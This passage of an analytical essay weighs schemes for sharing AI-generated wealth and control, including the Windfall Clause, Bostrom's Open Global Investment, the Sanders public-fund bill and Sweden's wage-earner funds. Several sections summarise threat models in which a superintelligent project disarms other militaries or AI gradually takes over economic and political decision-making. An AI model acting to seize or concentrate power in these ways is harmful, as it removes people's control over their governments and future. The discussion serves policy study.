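Some longtermists also ask who should own the rest of the universe, which self-replicating spacecraft might one day settle. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) estimate that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars are reachable, enough to support roughly 10³⁵ human lives. An equal split among everyone alive today would give each person at least 120 million stars.

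They point out that generosity becomes cheaper as wealth grows, though they don't argue for equal shares. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, which would take about six doublings, 5% of output would give every human $40,000 a year. They argue that in a world that rich, the most important thing is that the powerful give something. A state that could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output would do far more good by raising its giving from 0% to 0.1% than from 0.1% to 10%. They call this minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

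A socialist could welcome the $40,000 and still ask who owned the other 95%. But equal shares would be hard to maintain if people could create new people quickly. Bostrom and colleagues expect digital minds to be able to copy themselves. If every copy received a full share, those who made the most copies would end up with nearly everything. One solution they mention is to require anyone who wants to create a mind to first set aside enough to support it.

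A more detailed plan accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the critical essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the scenario's epilogue describes people receiving claims to space that they can sell, so those who are rich before AGI end up owning other people's galaxies. The critic considers this much worse than unequal luxury because, if resources could buy extra years of life, someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one.

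The critic would ban the sale of these claims, much as John Roemer's coupon socialism would stop people from selling their company shares for money. Another idea, from the plan itself, is to distribute 10% of the resources immediately, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. This would leave something for people born later and give them a chance to correct earlier mistakes.

Countries could also agree on shares before they know who will build superintelligence first. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to insurance. Two powers with equal chances of winning everything would both do better with a guaranteed half, if the first half is worth more to them than the second. A country that expects to win has much less reason to sign. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* calls for diplomatic frameworks for such treaties, probably with AI to monitor and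 enforce them.

Early deals are also risky because people may commit before they understand what they are giving up, and may no longer be able to earn it back by working. A forum version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* therefore suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal, and capping the fraction of future resources it can cover.

### A dividend now or a lower risk of catastrophe

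Suppose a public fund has $350 billion to spend this year. It can pay everyone a dividend or fund research and defences that reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand.

The second option would save, on average, 8.3 million of the people now alive, at about $42,000 each. Of these, 340,000 would be Americans, which works out to about $1 million per American saved. US government agencies commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million, so on their figures even a fund meant to benefit only living Americans should choose prevention, as long as the money reduced the risk by at least about one in 10,000.

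Households would not buy this protection with their dividends, because one that spent its $1,030 on pandemic defences would pay the whole cost and get almost none of the benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues make the same point against spending a windfall only on a basic income. Protection against extinction also benefits people in other countries. Villagers in Azerbaijan would get no dividend from an American fund, but if the fund paid for this protection, their safety would improve as much as that of people in Ohio.

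A longtermist would choose prevention even if it were far less effective. If a trillion people will live in the future provided that humanity survives, reducing the risk of extinction by about one in 30 million would justify spending $350 billion, at $10 million a life. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and a badly designed project might increase the risk. A careful longtermist would stop funding prevention when the good projects ran out, perhaps well before spending the full $350 billion. The rest could go to the poor or to building better institutions. William MacAskill's *Better Futures* treats improving the future as a complement to preventing near-term catastrophe.

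Since future people can't vote, a longtermist may want experts or trustees to decide on their behalf how to share the gains. But longtermism doesn't require this. O'Keefe and colleagues think everyone should have some voice in how distributors spend a windfall, perhaps by electing some of the people in charge.

A democratic socialist who supports the Sanders bill might try to have the fund both pay the dividend and use its votes to stop companies from releasing dangerous models, since its commission has to promote public safety. Sanders takes the danger seriously. Case describes a forum the senator held in April 2026, where American, Canadian and Chinese scientists agreed that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. But votes in American companies can't stop a foreign lab or a natural pandemic. Protection against those would cost money, and the bill doesn't list it among the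 uses for the dividend.

Other socialists would question how the choice is framed. Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025) argues that the danger is capitalists using AI for their own ends, not a robot uprising, so taking control away from them would itself help prevent harm. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* urges the left to accept at least that AI is developing dangerous capabilities. It argues that distrust of corporations is enough reason to slow the development of the most advanced systems, whatever one thinks about extinction.

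A democratic socialist thinks voters and the people they elect should make the decision. If voters heard the evidence and still chose the $1,030, she might think them foolish, but she would accept the result and campaign to change it.

In the third volume of *Capital*, Karl Marx wrote that even all existing societies together do not own the earth, but only have the use of it and must pass it on to later generations in better condition. A socialist who applied this to machines and inherited knowledge would see today's public as a trustee. She would pay for prevention first, then pay dividends only from what the fund could spend without shrinking.

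She would also want the living public to decide, since nobody else can, but within limits. A constitution might forbid voters to run down the fund or to spend nothing on preventing catastrophe. If they chose the dividend anyway, she would say they had spent money that was partly other people's. A longtermist might agree and conclude that an independent foundation should control the money. But she would rather enforce the constitution in court than give the fund to unelected trustees.

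## Whether a share of the income is secure without a share of control

Courts can protect a public fund or a profit-sharing pledge only while powerful people obey their rulings. The Windfall Clause relies heavily on that obedience, because it would leave the AI company entirely in private hands. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that they "largely avoid discussing who ought to control advanced AI" and ask only who should benefit from it. They sympathise with people who want all of humanity to have a say, and accept that further debate might prove those people right. But even if a company paid its windfall in shares instead of cash, the shares would carry no votes, partly to avoid legal complications. The public might help decide how to spend $488 billion a year, but it would have no say in whether the company released the system that earned the money.

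### Income that the owners can take back

Karl Marx thought that the distribution of income depends on who owns the means of production. His view suggests an argument against any plan that shares only the income:

1. Whoever controls production can change who gets the income from it.
2. They will keep paying people against their own interest only if those people can make them.
3. Working people have mostly done this by threatening to stop work.
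4. Once machines do all the work, that threat is empty.
5. People who receive income without control will therefore lose it when the owners no longer want to pay.

Before automation, a general strike in the hypothetical economy of 100 people would have stopped production and cost the ten owners their 40 of capital income. Once the machines need no labour, the owners receive all 300, and equal incomes would require them to give up 270 every year. They would then lose nothing from a strike and could keep the 270 by ending the payments.

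The argument seems to overlook the many people who already receive money from companies they don't control, such as bondholders, company pensioners and owners of non-voting shares. A company that stopped paying them would lose in court and find it hard to borrow again. But a company that could finance everything from its own profits would have little need for lenders. The recipients would then have to rely on the courts, which depend on a government willing to enforce their rulings, so the owners could take back the income only if they could control or defy the state.

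Those in control might not want to take back the income they share. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom imagines an investor who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, enough for every living person to have ten solar systems. He adds that nobody knows how generous people or governments would remain after such a transformation.

O'Keefe and colleagues write that the clause's success depends partly on governments and the public pressing companies to honour it. They also hope the payments will calm the public, since people who keep their standard of living are less likely to demand drastic change. But payments that calmed the public could weaken the pressure on companies to keep paying.

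### Safety writers reach a similar conclusion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to governments and culture as well as companies. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to do the work. When AI does the work instead, unions lose their leverage, consumers without wages have less influence, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Each loss can make the others worse, because companies that grow richer can influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to restrain them. Humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way without any AI rebelling.

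Socialists usually expect the owners to win, but Kulveit and colleagues fear for all of humanity, owners included. Competition might push companies to let AI make more and more decisions, until shareholders merely approved whatever the systems recommended. A public fund with half the votes would then control very little.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who noticed they were losing power might interrupt that progress while their votes still counted and they could still go on strike.

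Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, or because people can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies give programmers high salaries and free laundry because a rival might otherwise hire them. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove the financial motive, as oil does for governments that live on oil revenue and earn nothing extra by building schools.

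They give the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where nearly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite the country's more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals. They also suggest a warning sign for richer countries. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A government that came to depend that heavily on AI companies would need its citizens' work much less than it does now.

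### What happened in the oil states

The "resource curse" is the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals do worse in the long run. The economist Paul Krugman calls it "familiar though controversial" and notes that most of the discussion has concerned small or poor nations. The countries that lead in AI are mostly large or rich.

Norway is the best-known exception. It has saved about $2 trillion of oil money, and its people live well. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government, noting that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite research that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. Norway isn't a test of complete dependence, though, because most of its government's revenue still comes from other sources.

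Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer comparison. Between 1995 and 2014, each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year and an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that autocrats share oil money when they have reason to fear a revolt.

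Oman therefore supports the premise that owners share when others can force them to, but it also shows that people can have this power without going on strike. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could find rebels early and defeat them with drones. They also point out that a ruler who makes a concession can later withdraw it.

Retired people in rich democracies can't strike either, and few would start an uprising. They keep receiving pensions because they vote and because younger voters expect to grow old. Alaskans vote too, but their representatives spend most of what they withdraw from the state's oil fund on public services rather than dividends. Democratic control lets people decide how the money is used, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a payment.

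These cases suggest that people can protect their income without votes in the companies, provided they have power over the state that taxes or owns those companies. But in every case, rulers still needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who could refuse orders. If AI replaces these people as well, voters could lose the state's protection.

### AI-assisted coups and national rivalry

A president who wants to ignore an election needs thousands of people to go along with it, but with advanced AI might need only a handful. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* warns that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, which could make coups easier. Voters would struggle to supervise a secret government project. Only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice-President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after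 President Roosevelt died.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme and, by its own account, speculative case. The first project to develop superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Its leaders would then choose whether to give any power back. No contract or constitution would protect anyone's income from them, whether the project belonged to a company or a government.

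Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistributing most income also gives a state economic leverage over its people. Someone who lives entirely on a monthly government payment may hesitate to join a protest.

A nationalised American project might also make other countries race harder. Bostrom argues that China and other rivals would have more reason to build their own AGI if they could not buy into the American one. Countries in a race have less time to make their systems safe.

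Some safety writers are open to concentrated control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a project run jointly by several governments. Such a project would be more likely than regulated private companies to achieve a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with dangerous flaws. But a monopoly would be easier to abuse. A project under the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but it would be harder to set up and require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

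Socialists reply that a few unelected people already control AI, and that workers and users cannot vote them out. According to Senator Bernie Sanders's summary of his U.S. Senate bill, the eight richest Americans, all of whom it calls AI oligarchs, own more than $2.9 trillion. That is more than the poorest 59% of American households own together.

Private companies don't have armies or courts, however, and a government can fine them, regulate them or shut them down. Bostrom values this separation because the company and the government each have considerable power to stop the other. The separation would protect the public less if the two cooperated, as the Trotskyists who criticised Sanders expect, or if a company could build its own army.

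The risk of a coup depends partly on how many people would have to agree to it. A president and a few officials might be enough at a nationalised laboratory, and a founder and a few engineers at a private one. Under the Sanders bill, the public fund could block the private shareholders, and they could block the fund if they all voted together. The danger of a coup is therefore a much stronger objection to complete state control than to a public veto. But someone planning a coup would be unlikely to ask shareholders to approve it, so outsiders would also have to know who was using the most powerful systems and for what.

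### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's alternative to a government project is a model he calls Open Global Investment. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" in a preamble to a later version of *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, and says he developed it for comparison, not out of strong conviction.

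The companies could issue several classes of shares. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two classes, and founders and other key parties might receive Class C. If a company had a billion shares and paid the same profit on each, control might look like this:

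| Class | Number of shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 90% | 31% |
| B | 99 million | 9.9% | 34% |
| C | 1 million | 0.1% | 35% |

Class C holders would have more votes than all Class A holders combined, although they would receive only a thousandth of the profits. Ideally, Bostrom would spread both profits and votes widely. But if founders kept most of the Class C shares, ordinary investors would have little more control than people who received money from a Windfall Clause.

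Bostrom argues that even so, the model would spread ownership more evenly than an American state monopoly would. The US has about 4.2% of the world's population, so if Americans owned the whole project in equal shares, the worldwide Gini coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for share ownership around the world at 0.90 to 0.92.

That comparison does not show who would gain and who would lose. Under Open Global Investment, a garment worker in Dhaka and an American cleaner would both own nothing if they had no savings. A nationalised project would give the cleaner an equal stake, but the garment worker would still own nothing. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence under his plan, but thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. He expects governments to tax the profits, and suggests that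 charities and public funds could buy shares on behalf of the poor.

To stop the US government from confiscating the companies, Bostrom would place data centres in several countries whose governments could seize them if the US broke its promises. Foreign governments might also hold digital keys. For example, nine countries could each send a signed message at regular intervals. The data centres would shut down if fewer than four messages arrived, so any six countries could shut them down by withholding their messages. Bostrom also wants political and business leaders to own shares, so that they have a personal reason to oppose confiscation.

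*Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that the open global investment model is meant to be robust because it relies on property norms that have worked well in practice. But those norms developed in economies where owners needed workers. Bostrom's extra safeguards fit the socialist premise better, since they protect investors by letting them or their governments retaliate. People with nothing to invest would have to rely on their governments to retaliate for them.

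### When the government is both owner and regulator

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who proposed the AI Public Option, object that a government with shares in AI companies would profit from weaker rules. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, they argue, a fund that owned part of it would support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. A fund with half the shares would gain $2.5 trillion from that growth. A safety rule that cut Nvidia's original $5 trillion value by 10% would cost the fund $250 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each US resident would lose about $37 a year.

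As evidence, they write that Norway's wealth fund has substantial stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener, and that the government's dependence on these companies has held back its climate policy. They similarly criticize American public pension funds, whose duty to earn returns overrides other aims.

The Norwegian example is weak evidence against public shareholding. The wealth fund usually owns only a small part of each company, so it could not have changed that company's policies by itself. The Norwegian state owns 67% of Equinor, but it also taxes oil companies' profits and would depend on oil money even if it owned no shares. A government that takes half of a company's profits gains from higher profits whether it collects them as tax or as dividends.

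Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer taxes that don't depend on profit, which would avoid part of this problem. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed one on data centres' energy use, and others have suggested taxing AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The government would still collect more revenue if people used more AI, but it would lose none from a safety rule that reduced profits without reducing use.

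The two writers propose that governments build their own models to influence what AI does. Switzerland has already built one, Apertus, using licensed data and public supercomputers. The writers admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the leading private models on performance, but they consider it far more transparent. A good public model would give customers an alternative, which might make private companies behave better. The government would still need to regulate, because a public model could not stop a private laboratory from releasing something dangerous.

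In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if the two companies failed financially, the government should take them into public ownership, turn their research arms into national laboratories and run their data centres like electricity or water utilities. Investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares in November, which suggests that such a failure is not close. A public laboratory would have no share price to protect, but the government would still be judging the safety of its own products.

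In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) would let the public keep shares in AI companies but cap or suspend its votes. A fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI would hold the shares. Independent regulators and courts would apply the same laws to these companies as to any other. Kalash worries that companies might otherwise use a public stake of 1% to 5% as political protection against stricter treatment.

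These safeguards would make it harder for a president to use the shares to bully a company, but the government would still have a financial conflict because it would receive more money when profits rose. If the fund had no votes, the public would again receive income without having control.

Bernie Sanders wants the votes to "block decisions that hurt our citizens", as Schneier and Nathan Sanders quote him. According to its summary, his U.S. Senate bill would also reserve one of the commission's seven seats for someone with expertise in AI safety, who would need three allies to win a vote. If the commission blocked a profitable release and the fund lost a tenth of its $7 trillion, each resident's payment would fall by about $103 a year. Congress, not the commissioners, would be spending that money, and congressional leaders would draw up the lists of candidates for the next commission.

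Public shareholding could make owners more careful and regulators less so. By the logic of John Roemer's pollution example, citizens with equal shares in a public fund would have much less reason than a billionaire shareholder to vote for a reckless AI release. But a regulator whose government owned shares would have more to lose from strict rules. Where regulation is weak, a public veto would probably do more good than harm. In a country with a strong, independent regulator, an energy tax would raise money with less risk of corrupting the regulator than shares would.

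### A generous board and a reckless public

Suppose a company divides all its profits equally among everyone in the world, under an arrangement nobody can break, but a private board of nine people decides everything its AI does.

A socialist who feared only that the payments would stop would have no complaint left, but most socialists would still object that nine people could decide which jobs disappeared, who could use the system and what it told them, while everyone else had to live with the results. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the wide distribution they wanted, and a longtermist who trusted the board might accept the arrangement. But a longtermist who fears a lasting concentration of power should object almost as strongly as a socialist, because the nine could make every payment on time and still use their AI to take over governments and then choose their own successors indefinitely.

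Now suppose the public controls the AI. After an honest debate, 60% of voters choose to release a system that would double everyone's income but has a one-in-20 chance of killing everyone.

A longtermist would object that the vote risks the lives of 415 million living people on average, and of everyone who might be born later. Future people had no vote, and the 40% who voted against the release would die with the rest. A longtermist would want an independent body with the power to stop the release.

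A democratic socialist might call the decision terrible but legitimate. But if the vote had been limited to Americans, about 95% of the people at risk would have had no say, which conflicts with the socialist principle that the people a decision affects should make it. A worldwide vote would answer that objection, but she would still have to decide whether a majority may risk the minority's lives. Some socialists would reply that profit-seeking boards are much more likely than voters to take such a risk, which may be true but would not make this vote any safer.

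An independent body with full control of the AI would bring back the problem of the private board. A body that could only veto proposals would be less dangerous, since it couldn't order a release, cut off anyone's income or use the AI for its own ends. The public could have the same veto over the company managers' proposals. If a release needed the consent of both, neither nine people nor a reckless majority could impose it alone. Useful systems would sometimes arrive late, and some patients might die waiting for a drug that one side had blocked. Socialists would also want more than a veto, because the company would still decide what its AI is for.

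## Who carries out the change, and when

A public body can veto an AI company's plans or collect part of its profits only if the owners agree or someone forces them to accept it. A company could agree by signing a pledge, or a legislature could force it by passing a law. Workers could also apply force by striking, though what they win usually lasts only if it is written into a contract or a law.

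| Route | Who must agree | What might make them agree | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge by a firm | Its directors | Goodwill from staff and customers, fear of taxation or seizure | The firm and the recipient by agreement, or a court |
| Law | Legislators, usually a president or monarch, and the courts | Voters, campaigners and lobbyists | A later legislature, or a court |
| Pressure from organised workers | Employers or the government | Strikes and union members' votes | Employers or the government, once workers can no longer retaliate |

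### Signing before anyone has won

O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to sign the Windfall Clause while nobody knows which of them, if any, will earn a windfall. At that stage, each firm would be promising part of a fortune it will probably never have. Once one firm is clearly ahead, signing would mean giving up money it expects to receive, and its rivals' promises would be worthless because they would never have to pay.

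They also expect an early negotiation, while economic circumstances are "calm", to produce better terms than one held after some people have become much richer and others resent it. A late fight over the money would be expensive for both sides. They add that people give more to charity when they commit in advance, partly because they are reluctant to give up what they already have. The studies behind this claim are about individuals, but they may also apply to companies because individuals run them.

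Staff can also push a firm to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues point to protests by researchers at Google and Microsoft over how the companies used AI, and to a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. So even the voluntary route relies partly on the bargaining power of workers, in this case a few thousand scarce researchers. Firms will have less reason to please them as AI takes over more of the research.

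The proposal's bluntest argument to firms is that they may not keep everything even if they refuse to pledge a share. If AI threw millions out of work while a few companies became immensely rich, governments would come under great pressure to tax or seize those companies. People who expected money from a pledge would have a reason to defend the firm that made it. This protection might be strongest abroad, because a country that seized a signatory's local business would anger the other countries expecting a share.

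The pledge is worth its price as insurance only if it greatly reduces the risk of seizure. In the Windfall Clause's main example, a firm with $5 trillion in profits owes $488 billion. Suppose that without a pledge there is a 30% chance that governments will take half the profits, an expected loss of $750 billion. A firm that signs loses the $488 billion for certain and still risks losing half of what remains, so signing saves it money on average only if the pledge cuts the chance of seizure from 30% to below about 12%.

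Signing could even make a seizure more likely. A firm that promises to share a windfall may look as if it expects one, which could make it a target for politicians who favour nationalisation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a signature should suggest the opposite, since directors ought to be most willing to sign when a windfall is unlikely. But they doubt that the public would reason this way.

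They give one precedent in which fear of nationalisation prompted an offer. In 1946, the uranium company Union Minière offered the Belgian Congo's colonial government a cheque for social welfare. This is a poor model for a pledge, because the company made the offer after earning the profits and chose the amount itself, and a governor whom the Congolese had not elected turned it down on their behalf. The refused offer could not protect the company, and the independent Congolese state took over the mines in 1967.

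### Do such offers buy off stronger demands?

Cooper, writing for the socialist group Workers' Voice, thinks technology bosses support public funds because they want to "buy off the working masses" without giving up the property that makes them rich. On this view, Alaska's oil companies can treat the state's share of their revenue as a public relations expense.

O'Keefe and colleagues themselves recommend the clause in similar terms. They tell firms it may protect them from heavy taxes, and they hope people who receive payments will be less likely to demand drastic change. They call this stability, though many socialists would call it a bribe. Rewriting the clause would not easily settle the disagreement, because a pledge that left the firm as exposed to taxation as before would meet the socialist objection but remove one of the firm's main reasons to sign.

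German trade unionists had a similar argument half a century ago, over funds that would hold company shares on workers' behalf. *Contradictions of Social Democracy* (Ikebe, 2022) describes how IG Metall, the metalworkers' union and by far the country's largest, opposed the funds. The union believed they would not raise members' pay, would give workers a stake in their employers' profits, and would offer only an illusion of control. In April 1973 a council of the national union federation backed a fund by 55 votes to 52, and the plan soon lost momentum. In France, Charles de Gaulle's government had already made profit-sharing compulsory in 1967, against the unions' wishes.

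Supporters of a modest share can answer that a large share is worth nothing if the public never wins it. Suppose the public can have 5% of the AI companies now, or hold out for a one-in-five chance of 50%. Holding out is worth 10% on average, twice the offer. But the public may be able to accept 5% and keep campaigning, and accepting is the better choice if it leaves more than a one-in-nine chance of winning the 50% later. If the chance of winning 50% was below 10% to begin with, the public should take the 5% even if that ends the campaign.

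These sums include only money, and a socialist who wants control would see little value in a 5% share without votes. They also hold only if the small share is binding and lasts. OpenAI's cap on returns didn't last, and neither did the most ambitious attempt by a Western labour movement to gain ownership through law.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

The Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO) wanted employers to pay the same wage for the same work, however profitable they were. Suppose a car maker could afford to pay 120 and a sawmill 80, and both paid 100. The car workers would each give up 20 to the car maker's shareholders, which would not help the sawmill's staff. LO's 1971 congress asked for a study of these "excess profits", and the LO economist Rudolf Meidner led it.

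Meidner, Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond presented their plan on 27 August 1975, which Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) commemorates. About 18,000 union members answered written questions about it, and LO's congress endorsed a revised version in June 1976. In *Employee Investment Funds* (1978), Meidner lists the plan's aims as supporting the wage policy, countering the concentration of wealth and giving employees more influence over the economy. He had told a union magazine more bluntly that "we cannot change society without also changing ownership", according to Westerberg's *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (2022).

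Under the Meidner Plan, companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would have had to issue new shares every year to funds that the unions controlled. The report recommended shares worth 20% of profits. For example, a robot maker with 1,000 shares worth $100 each and a profit of $10,000 would owe the funds 20 new shares, worth about $2,000. As Bruenig points out in *The Meidner Plan for Socialism*, the company would keep its cash. The old shareholders' stake would fall from 100% to about 98%. Local employees would cast the funds' votes at first. Once a fund held a large enough stake, boards appointed by the national unions would take over the voting.

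The more profitable a company was, the sooner the funds would have owned half of it. If its annual profits were a fraction r of its value and the funds received 20% of those profits in shares, they would have owned half after ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + 0.2r) years, assuming they didn't use their dividends to buy more.

| Annual profit as a share of the company's value | Years to a majority if the funds get 10% of profits | Years to a majority if the funds get 20% of profits |
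|---|---|---|
| 5% | 139 | 70 |
| 10% | 70 | 35 |
| 15% | 47 | 23 |
| 20% | 35 | 18 |

New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* gives a range of about 20 to 35 years for the funds to gain majority ownership at the recommended rate. According to OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's 8 Trillion Question*, the funds might have gained majority ownership of the car maker Volvo within 20 years and working control in five. A large minority stake is often enough for working control when the other shareholders are scattered.

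The plan would work much more slowly on today's AI companies. A chipmaker roughly like Nvidia, worth $5 trillion with $200 billion in annual profits, would stay in private hands for about 87 years. A lab that lost money would owe the funds no shares.

LO and the Social Democratic Party weakened the plan in stages. In 1978 they limited it to companies with more than 500 employees. In 1981 they dropped the compulsory share issues at the urging of Kjell-Olof Feldt, who soon became finance minister. The funds would instead buy shares on the market with tax money. In December 1983 parliament passed a law creating five regional funds, financed by a small payroll charge and a 20% tax on profits above 500,000 kronor. Union members held seven of the nine seats on each board.

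Each of the five funds could hold at most 8% of the votes in a listed company, which limited their combined share to 40%. Payments into the funds would end in 1990. Furendal and O'Neill (2022) recount in *Work, Justice, and Collective Capital Institutions* that a photographer caught Feldt writing a mocking poem about the scheme in parliament during the debate.

By the end of 1991, the funds owned 2.6% of the Stockholm stock exchange. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish Wage-Earner Funds*, found that the funds had generally met their financial targets but held too little stock to give workers much influence. Westerberg judges their returns slightly less favourably, mainly because share prices fell in 1990 and 1991. Many business owners also refused to deal with the funds. One fund was a big investor in the clothing company H&M, but the majority owner would not accept the fund's candidate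 for the board.

A centre-right government took office in 1991, and its first bill abolished the funds. The government sold their shares and divided the money between research foundations and venture capital funds, partly to prevent the Social Democrats from bringing the scheme back. The companies that had paid the profits tax received shares in the venture capital business. One of the new funds, Bure, later invested in private hospitals and schools.

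### Who defeated the plan?

Employers are usually said to have turned the public against Sweden's wage-earner funds, with what the Social Democratic leader Olof Palme called the most comprehensive scaremongering campaign in the country's history. As the campaign intensified between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition to the funds rose from 38% to 57% and support fell from 27% to 15%. On 4 October 1983, at least 75,000 people marched against the funds.

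Ikebe instead blames the party's leaders, who never wanted the original plan. The dates support this explanation. The party and LO published their first diluted version in February 1978, two months before the first business campaign, and had given up compulsory share issues by February 1981, before the campaign peaked. Many ordinary members still preferred the original plan, but the unions and the party were so centralised that these members could not organise against their leaders. Some socialists further left didn't defend the original plan because they doubted that ownership by top-down unions would give workers much control.

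The employers may still be partly responsible despite the dates, because the leaders may have retreated in expectation of a fight with business. Westerberg thinks the employers' refusal to compromise helped push the party to soften each version. He also points to changes in the economy. The leaders defended the funds as a source of capital for industry during the slump of the late 1970s, but once Sweden had deregulated its financial markets in the 1980s, companies could easily raise money elsewhere.

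Public hostility contributed less to the funds' abolition than the polls suggest. Voters ranked the funds only sixth among their concerns in 1982 and sixteenth in 1985, and the Social Democrats won both elections. By then the party was defending a scheme that few of its own supporters were excited about, which probably made the funds easy to abolish.

The original plan might not have survived either. If it had started in 1977 and companies had earned 10% a year, the funds would have owned about a quarter of their shares by 1991, too little to outvote the private owners if they voted together. Sweden held an election every three years, so at that rate of profit the plan would have had to survive about a dozen elections before the funds reached a majority.

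### The American debate in 2026

Sam Altman was offering the Trump administration a stake in OpenAI well before Bernie Sanders announced his bill, according to Lichtenberg. Altman and Sanders met for an hour on 3 June, two days after the announcement, at Altman's request. Cooper reports that Altman supported the general idea of public ownership but rejected a 50% stake, and would not commit to curbing AI companies' election spending. The bill can't have prompted Altman's earlier offer, but offering 5% may still help to head off a demand for 50%.

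Some executives are worried about expropriation. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said that week that he had spent six months telling other technology bosses "we're going to be nationalized". He wanted them to stop boasting that AI had let them fire most of their staff.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose research lies behind the Sanders bill, see voluntary deals as the main danger. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, an essay on the Law and Political Economy blog, they warn that Trump and Altman could co-opt the idea. Instead of paying a tax, the companies would negotiate privately with the president, and the public would probably get non-voting shares or a contractual cut of revenue. The public might never learn what the companies received in return, and this administration or a later one could cancel the deal. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) favour public stakes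 in companies, but in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* they similarly complain that Trump has acquired such stakes with little or no public debate.

A law would be more open than a private deal, but Sweden's experience suggests it would not necessarily last longer. A future Congress could sell the Sanders fund's shares and spend the money on something else.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that a tax with fixed rules would protect the companies from sudden demands by the president, such as the order that made Anthropic withdraw its Fable model. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly tell firms that giving up something on known terms is safer than waiting to see what a government takes. But the two proposals would take very different amounts, and few boards would give up half the company in exchange for predictability.

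The law's supporters don't need the boards' consent, but they do need to get a bill through Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, so a reintroduced bill should have a better chance of a hearing. It would probably still need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, unless its supporters could use the special procedure for budget bills. Trump would then have to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

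The courts could also strike it down. Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend it by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case shows that a tax need not be in cash, but it doesn't settle whether Congress may take half of a company and half of its votes. The legal scholar Ilya Somin considers that unconstitutional.

Public opinion looks more favourable. Verasight, a polling firm, surveyed 1,690 US adults and found that 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc notes that question wording can affect such results. People might answer differently if the question mentioned that their pension funds would lose money or that politicians would choose the fund's managers. In Sweden, opposition grew by 19 points in less than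 a year of campaigning, and American AI companies could afford a much bigger campaign if the bill had a serious chance of passing.

Unions represented a large majority of employees in Meidner's Sweden, but only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union today. Even at their strongest, Swedish unions could not get their own party to adopt the full plan, so American unions are unlikely to win half of the AI industry on their own.

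### How long workers' bargaining power will last

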